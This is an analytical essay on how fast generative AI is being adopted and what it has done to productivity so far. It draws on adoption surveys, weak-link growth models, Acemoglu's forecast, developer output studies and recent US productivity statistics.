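Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, had almost no adoption lag. According to Fink and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of its traffic came from the United States at launch, but within a month the American share had fallen to about 25 per cent. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million users a month.

Generative AI has also spread quickly among workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that 41 per cent of employed Americans used it for their jobs in late 2025 and 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of employed people in a European Central Bank survey of the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18 per cent used it daily.

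A smaller share of firms than of workers say they use AI. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used it in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share of all American employers saying yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7 per cent over six surveys, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

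Far fewer people use generative AI every day than use it at all. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 12 per cent of American workers used it for work every day in November 2025. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives about 13 per cent for all working-age adults.

Hours are the most useful measure for productivity. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports these figures from workers' own estimates:

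| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If users work average hours, AI assisted about 15 per cent of a weekly user's working time in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2026. About three quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from people using it more.

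If the share of assisted hours keeps rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, it will take 35 years to reach half of all working time, but only about eight if it keeps growing by 28 per cent a year. Two years of data can't show which is more likely. The measure also leaves out work that AI systems do unattended, and this omission grows as they take on longer tasks.

A small group of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Nine per cent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. More than half of workers did not use AI even once a month.

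The same pattern appears across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 40 per cent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that this share reaches half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks.

### Why the surveys give such different figures

Estimates of AI use in America at the end of 2025 ranged from about 10 to 78 per cent. The table combines figures from Allen, from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

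| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm used language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm used any AI, according to executives | 78% |

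The measured spread of a technology depends on whether one counts firms or workers, because a small share of firms employs most workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce. If all of these firms and no others used AI, fewer than 1 per cent of firms would use it, but more than half of workers would have an employer that did.

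Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason for the disagreement. But when the Census Bureau weights its estimate by employment, the figure rises only from 18 to 32 per cent, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78 per cent. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the wording of the questions, the choice of firms and the people who answer.

The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The reported rate rose from about 10 to about 18 per cent, although firms can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. A firm that used AI only to write job advertisements could now answer yes.

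In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in response to an executive order. The share of firms answering yes barely changed, going from 24.6 per cent to 24.2 and then 25.0. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports a rise in the share that did not know, so figures from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

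Survey answers also depend on the respondent's position. Executives may know about systems that ordinary staff never see, but they may also feel pressure to report that their firm is using AI. Employees sometimes use it without telling their managers.

Other headline figures describe unusual groups of firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two such figures. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that 55.9 per cent of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

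A firm can also count as a user even if it uses AI very little. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026, *Firm Data on AI*) found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Census figures best show how many firms have started using AI, but the share of working hours spent using it better indicates how much output per hour could have changed.

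### What shorter lags mean for productivity

A shorter adoption lag raises the level of productivity in countries that used to get technology late. If the best available technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year and a country's firms are 45 years behind it, their productivity is 51 per cent of the best possible. If the lag falls to 15 years, they reach 80 per cent, a gain of 56 per cent. Spread over sixty years, that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Once the lag stops falling, growth returns to 1.5 per cent.

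This calculation assumes the firms use the newer technology as fully as the leaders do. If they buy a few computers and otherwise work as before, most of the gain doesn't happen. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that such limited use was common in the twentieth century, when technology arrived sooner but incomes still diverged.

Countries that already get new technology early have less to gain from faster spread. Smartphones and fast mobile networks spread within a few years in the 2010s, yet American output per hour grew only about half as fast as in the post-war decades. The recent inventions may have been less valuable, but their rapid spread was evidently not enough to restore the earlier growth rate.

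Shorter lags would mainly help abler people's inventions reach other countries sooner. They are weak evidence that firms now reorganise faster, because a firm can start using a technology without reorganising.

### American war production

The United States reorganised much of its industry within about three years during the Second World War. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched to making tanks, engines and aircraft. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and about 96,000 in 1944. If an economy can change what it makes that quickly, a delay of several decades is not inevitable.

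But the economic historian Alexander Field found that manufacturing's total factor productivity fell during the mobilisation. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), he blames the sudden switch to products that firms had little experience of making, and shortages of materials that left workers and machines idle. The hours needed to build a ship or bomber fell steeply as individual factories gained experience, but these improvements did not make up for the disruption elsewhere.

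Output could rise while productivity fell because the country used far more labour and equipment. Unemployment dropped from about 10 per cent in 1941 to about 1 per cent in 1944, and many women took factory jobs. If output rises by 50 per cent while the combined input of labour and capital rises by 70 per cent, total factor productivity (TFP) falls by 12 per cent.

Wartime productivity is hard to measure because weapons have no ordinary market price. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because factories had returned to civilian goods by then. Productivity in 1948 was still below its 1941 level. Much of what firms had learned about making bombers was of little use for making cars.

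The war also removed obstacles that firms normally face. The government decided what to produce, guaranteed to buy it and paid for many of the new plants, so managers did not have to find customers, persuade lenders or work out what to make. Firms with a more able workforce would have to discover which new products and methods made the best use of it, because a government could not specify these in advance. The war therefore shows that an economy can move people and machines within a few years, but it gives no reason to expect productivity to rise as quickly.

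## Tasks that more intelligence does not speed up

Some tasks take as long as ever, even in an economy that reorganises as quickly as wartime America did. Doctors who want to know whether a drug still works after five years, for example, have to wait five years. Such a task is a bottleneck if it is hard to replace and limits total output however well people do the other tasks.

### Two tasks that need each other

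Suppose a firm designs and tests machine parts, and the two tasks are equally important. Let *x* be the amount of design work it gets done and *y* the amount of testing, both starting at 1. Its output is

1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*y*)

If the firm's designers become ten times as productive, output rises from 1 to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If they become infinitely productive, the design term disappears and output only doubles. The arithmetic is the same as for a job with two steps that each take half a day. Removing one step still leaves half a day's work, so the firm can finish at most twice as many jobs.

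The result depends on how easily one task can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The formula above uses an elasticity of 0.5, but it would be higher if computer simulations could replace much of the testing. The table shows the gain in output for different elasticities.

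| Elasticity of substitution | Design 15% better | Design ten times better | Design infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 34% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 7.2% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 216% | no limit |
| 2 | 7.4% | 333% | no limit |

Wage studies suggest an improvement of roughly 15 per cent for 15 points of IQ, and the elasticity hardly matters for a gain of that size. Bottlenecks are therefore a minor problem for a population whose intelligence rises by one standard deviation. They matter far more for AI that can do some tasks thousands of times faster than people.

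### When a limit becomes a delay

A bottleneck that never improves limits the size of the gain but does not delay it. If design becomes ten times better overnight and testing stays the same, the firm gets its whole 82 per cent gain on the first day.

The length of the delay depends almost entirely on how fast the slower task improves. Suppose testing also becomes ten times better, but at only 2 per cent a year. Output will eventually be ten times as high, but the firm will wait 67 years for half of that gain and 116 years for all of it. If testing improves by 10 per cent a year, half the gain arrives in 14 years.

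The slower task also makes up a larger share of costs. Testing rises from half of the firm's costs to 91 per cent once design is ten times better, so further improvements in design are worth very little.

### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much extra intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this the marginal return to intelligence. He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could limit the return:

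- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments get in the way. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
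- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Chaos and physical law limit the size of the gain, however long people wait. The other three obstacles mostly delay it, because people can build a larger particle accelerator, develop a faster experiment or change a law. Amodei expects these obstacles to limit the benefits of intelligence at first, but expects intelligence to make many of them avoidable later. He calls the list a guess and doesn't estimate how long each obstacle would last.

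### Cowen on people and institutions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, considers the human obstacles the most important. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) starts with cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy, as testing did in the example. Much of American GDP already comes from government or sectors it subsidises, and Cowen expects these to adopt AI slowly or use it badly.

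Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes Cowen's list of constraints, which includes energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. He argues that each matters more as AI gets stronger. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen thinks AI will raise yearly growth only from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent because of such bottlenecks. After forty years, output would be about 22 per cent higher than without the extra growth.

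The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports the direction of Cowen's argument, but the half-point figure seems to be a judgement rather than a calculation. His argument also applies more to AI than to a population that becomes more intelligent. Regulators, teachers and hospital managers would become more capable along with everyone else, whereas an AI system may have to wait for approval from people who are no more capable than before. More intelligent officials would still need votes and court rulings to change the rules, so this part of the delay would shrink but not disappear.

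### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much bottlenecks slow growth. They call bottlenecks weak links, and extend Kremer's O-ring argument from single products to the economy. Jones here is Charles Jones of Stanford, not Garett Jones, who studied national IQ.

In their model, output depends on a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

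(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*e* / (1 − *e*))

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With *s* and *e* both at 0.5, the factor is 2, as in the example of design and testing. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent if *e* is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. On that figure, infinitely good machines for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

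Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. These studies mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and in the model the elasticity between workers and capital is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. This fits a low elasticity, because a task that becomes very cheap earns a smaller share of income when other tasks can't easily be replaced.

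The result is very sensitive to the choice of elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones in which AI takes over half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2. The gain would be 35 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100 per cent with 0.5.

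### The growth path

Jones and Tonetti looked at past automation to see how fast the weak links might disappear. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and an error in it would affect everything that follows from it.

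They calculate that machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Without any new automation after 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its later TFP growth. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to fast-improving machines, because the weak links soon limit the gain from better machines for tasks that are already automated.

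Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If automation continues at its historical pace, yearly growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In newer simulations, from Charles Jones's May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slow path hardly changes and growth on the fast path reaches 13 per cent.

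The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4 per cent, a rate the United States has not sustained, so it is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

In the slow simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 per cent to people forever. After that, growth explodes in the first case and in the second falls towards the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. Most of the possible gain depends on the last few tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, infinitely productive machines for 95 per cent of tasks would multiply output by only 3.6.

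In the model, bottlenecks that reduce the value of machine intelligence can raise the value of human intelligence. In the long run, the weak links are the tasks that only people can do, and more able people would do those tasks better. If people became 15 per cent better at them, output would be 15 per cent higher in an economy where machines did everything else.

### Acemoglu's forecast and what followed

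In 2024, Acemoglu made the best-known cautious forecast of AI's effect on productivity. According to MIT Sloan, he began with earlier research suggesting that AI could replace or assist nearly 20 per cent of the tasks in the American labour market, and judged that firms could do so profitably for about a quarter of these. In Fortune (2024), he multiplied the resulting 4.6 per cent of tasks by an average productivity gain of about 14 per cent. This implied that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.06 per cent a year.

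Acemoglu's estimate is low because it counts so few tasks as affected by AI, not because the other tasks hold back the gain. Critics therefore mostly questioned his inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applies the same accounting framework as Acemoglu's to data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system.

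*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions that would produce a larger figure. In its middle scenario for the start of 2030, AI can help with 30 per cent of the work people do, firms use it for 40 per cent of that work, and it cuts costs by about a third where they use it. Labour earns 60 per cent of income, so TFP rises by about 3 per cent. More investment and the shift of work from people to machines bring the total gain in GDP to 8.3 per cent. The lowest scenario gives 1.6 per cent, slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the highest 32 per cent.

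Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. The study comes from an institute that belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI, but readers can change its assumptions and recalculate the results.

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates of the gains from AI. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Acemoglu's latest figures as 0.55 per cent for total factor productivity (TFP) over a decade and 1 to 1.5 per cent for GDP. Acemoglu also says that very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

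The 14 per cent figure came from early AI tools, and AI has improved a great deal since. Charles Jones notes in his slides that Claude Opus 4.5, by then several months old, did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's inputs now seem to understate what AI can do. His caution about how much of this reaches national output is easier to defend, since programmers using AI have increased their code output much more than their software releases.

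National figures can't yet confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate, because a gain of 0.06 per cent a year would be too small to detect in one year of such noisy data. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that Erik Brynjolfsson puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the past decade, and attributes the increase to AI. In Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok finds no sign of AI in the statistics on employment, productivity or inflation.

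### More able researchers

Besides doing existing work better, more intelligent people should produce more new ideas.

Growth economists describe this with an idea production function:

*dA/dt* = *v* · *R*^λ · *A*^φ

*A* is the stock of useful ideas, *R* is the amount of research and *v* is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ works like the one in Lucas's equation for skill. A lasting increase in research has a growth effect if φ equals one, but only a level effect if φ is lower.

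The evidence favours the level effect. Earlier estimates used by Korinek and colleagues imply that 1 per cent more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 per cent. If abler researchers were equivalent to 15 per cent more research, the stock would end up about 5 per cent higher. With λ at one and ideas growing by 1.67 per cent a year, half of that gain would take about 14 years.

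The gain could be much larger if discoveries depend on exceptional people. A rise of 15 points in average IQ would increase the share of people above 145 about 17-fold, from roughly one in 740 to one in 44. If research grew in proportion, the stock of ideas would eventually be 2.7 times as large.

But researchers also need laboratories, materials and time for experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments are equally important and combine in the same way as design and testing. If thinking increases 17-fold and experiments stay the same, the amount of research rises by only 89 per cent. The stock of ideas then ends up about 25 per cent higher, and half of that gain comes in about the first 12 years.

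Korinek and colleagues find a similarly slow effect for AI. In their highest scenario, research in 2030 is about 32 per cent above its normal level. If research stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 per cent larger, but in 2030 it is only 0.6 per cent larger. They think the true effect is probably greater, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

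### From a bacterial oddity to a medicine

Gene editing illustrates the delay between a discovery and its use. Researchers found the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in bacteria in 1987. In 2012 biochemists showed that they could make the bacterial defence system containing these sequences cut DNA at a chosen place. British regulators approved the first medicine based on it in November 2023.

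Amodei uses the first 25 years as evidence that cleverer scientists could have made the discovery much sooner, but part of that time was a wait for data. Biologists realised in 2005 that many of the sequences matched the DNA of viruses, and they needed large genome databases to see this. Cleverer scientists might have saved some of those years, but they could not have found the matches before the databases existed.

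Greater intelligence would probably have done less to shorten the eleven years after 2012. Companies had to make the treatment safe, produce it reliably and test it on people with sickle-cell disease. Doctors then followed these patients for at least a year to see whether their attacks of pain stopped. Even an approved medicine adds little to national output until hospitals can afford it and know how to give it.

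### Finding ways round the bottlenecks

Amodei replies that intelligence can also change the slow step itself. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or design clinical trials that need fewer patients. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of his essay, one reader goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but even if a faster method is possible, we don't know how soon somebody will find it.

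The covid vaccines show that a bottleneck can ease quickly. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Trials took most of that year, whereas earlier vaccines had usually needed many years. Governments saved time by paying for factories in advance and letting stages of testing overlap, and the virus was so common that trials soon had enough infections to test whether the vaccine worked. Much of the speed came from money and urgency, so it is only indirect evidence of what greater intelligence could do.

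Another reply accepts the weak-links model but disputes how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do all the human work that growth depends on. It expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that automation can eventually become complete even when tasks are hard to replace. Models of very fast growth also need complete automation to arrive quickly, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes of one such model.

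Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. If robots are rewiring old buildings more cheaply than electricians by the early 2030s, Jones and Tonetti's slow path is probably wrong.

Another indicator would be the share of national income that goes to the owners of AI systems. If weak links continue to limit output, this share should eventually fall as AI gets cheaper, as it did for computers, but it should keep rising if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. Computers' share also rose during the boom of the late 1990s, so a few years of growth would not show which is happening.

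For research, the best test of whether greater intelligence helps people get around a bottleneck is how long each step takes. If greater intelligence only produces more candidate drugs, more of them will enter trials, but each trial will last about as long as before. If it helps researchers get around the bottleneck, the time from a drug's first test in people to its approval should fall without regulators accepting weaker evidence.

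## What AI has done to productivity so far

AI tools that write, answer questions and program have made many adults more capable in their current jobs. This is the closest real case to a whole workforce becoming more capable within a few years. So far, researchers have found large productivity gains on individual tasks but very small ones across whole firms. American productivity growth has also sped up, but it began to do so before most firms used AI.

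### Gains in single tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered questions by chat for a large software company. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

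Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of problems. By the wage estimates in earlier sections, a 15 per cent gain is about what 15 extra IQ points would add to a worker's output.

The gain was about 30 per cent for the least skilled and least experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their answers fell a little. Agents kept part of their gain when the software failed and offered no suggestions, so they had evidently learned from it. The agents' job had not changed, which supports the quick-gains view, at least for this kind of work.

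Faster customer service chats don't always solve more problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. But the study found no fall in the number of customers who had to get in touch again, and some evidence that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines.

Early results for programmers varied more. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers, in which a tool that suggested code raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers of open-source software were 19 per cent slower with AI. Neither result is a good guide to the effect of today's coding agents, which can carry out whole tasks.

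### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting.

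Ten months later, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI, and with more use it reached about 1.5 times its old level by April 2026. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. Either better AI models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

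The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The quarter who used AI most roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may also use AI more. Output rose by 44 per cent in collections of code that the company started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise that could be due to chance. Old code may slow the benefits of AI much as old factories slowed the benefits of electric motors, but the newer code also used more modern technology.

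Code review became the new bottleneck. The number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but problems that make code harder to maintain can take years to appear.

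Ten months is much less than the four to seven years that large firms seem to have needed for computers. However, He and colleagues describe the company as close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on its main tool, or about $19 for each proposed change. The study doesn't cover sales or profits, and a proposed change is only a step towards a usable product.

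### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured the later steps. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

The table shows the combined effect of software that completes a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a finished version of a program for people to use.

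| Measure of output | After adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, counted in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Some of the drop at the top of the table is probably not a real loss, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. Further down, people still have to decide what to build, check the changes, make them work together and judge when a product is ready. If they do this no faster than before, finished code has to wait for them.

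Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If coding and all later work are equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 means that making coding 2.8 times as productive raises final output by 24 per cent. Infinitely productive coding would raise it by only 26 per cent.

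The later steps can also become faster. The company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its reviewing to AI within months, and Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look for places where people spend too much time. Releases have risen by about 10 per cent with code completion and by a further 20 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer.

A count of releases could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Demirer and colleagues could not observe most software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses, where the benefit may be larger.

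### What firms and their workers report

Effects on whole firms have been much smaller. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives, 89 per cent said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was a gain of 0.29 per cent. It was largest among British information and communications firms, at about 0.8 per cent.

These numbers are rough because executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every small effect as 2.5 per cent and every large one as 7.5 per cent. An executive could easily miss a 1 per cent gain among the other things that affect sales, so some of those who reported no effect may have had a small one. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before much of the recent progress in AI agents.

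The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and the Americans expected about 2.3 per cent. Their past forecasts of their own sales have been fairly accurate, but they have no such record of forecasting the effects of a new technology.

Danish records give a more objective picture of workers. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

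Pay and hours changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar non-users, and the data rule out average effects above 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change how many people they employed overall, or how many young people.

The study does not measure output, because the Danish data on firms' sales ended in 2022. Since 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, their employers may have been getting more work for the same pay. But if AI had made typical users 15 per cent more productive, some of that gain would probably have shown up in their pay, since most of them negotiate it every year.

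Chatbots gave some users new tasks, such as checking AI's answers and writing rules for its use. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had new tasks because of AI, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Workers reported the greatest benefits where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff. In those workplaces, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. This fits the view that productivity gains depend on redesigning work, but employers may have promoted chatbots mainly where they were already useful.

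### The American productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which came out on 8 December, gives these rates for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
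| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9 per cent is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but it is a yearly rate, calculated from a rise in output per hour of about 1.2 per cent in three months. Such figures vary widely. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) gives the previous quarter's rate as 2.1 per cent, and the two quarters before that must have averaged only about 1.3 per cent to produce 2.4 per cent for the whole year. The Bureau also revises its estimates, and its first figure for the third quarter was 3.6 per cent.

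Productivity has grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, so output per hour is about 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But growth has only returned to its average since 1947, and it is still slower than in the computer boom.

### The argument over 2025 and 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the benefits of AI had become visible (summarised in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He based his estimate of 2.7 per cent productivity growth for 2025 on the fact that the economy had kept growing while the government had just cut its estimate of new jobs that year from 584,000 to 181,000. He concluded that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but said that confirming the trend would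 take several more periods of strong growth.

Later figures have weakened part of this case. In February, forecasters expected growth of 3.7 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) puts that quarter's growth at 0.2 per cent. The difference lowers output for 2025 as a whole by only about 0.2 per cent, but it reduces growth between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 by almost 0.9 percentage points. Productivity growth has since stayed above 2 per cent, so the faster trend has not disappeared.

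It also seems early for the returns on firms' investment in AI to show up in official productivity figures. In the J-curve theory, those figures overstate growth only once firms' uncounted investment has levelled off. The share of American firms using AI rose by about two fifths in the eleven months to October 2026, so many firms have only just begun to train their staff and redesign their work.

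Syverson, who helped to develop the J-curve theory, looked at much the same figures and was more cautious. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, he wrote that it was too early to know whether AI was raising national productivity. He found that productivity growth had risen from about 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year, beginning in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. The acceleration may have started because more people were changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic ended. Syverson thinks AI could be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts.

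Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that employers kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have been reducing the surplus since. If a firm has 100 people doing work that 95 could do, and it does not replace five who leave, its output per hour rises by about 5 per cent without any new technology.

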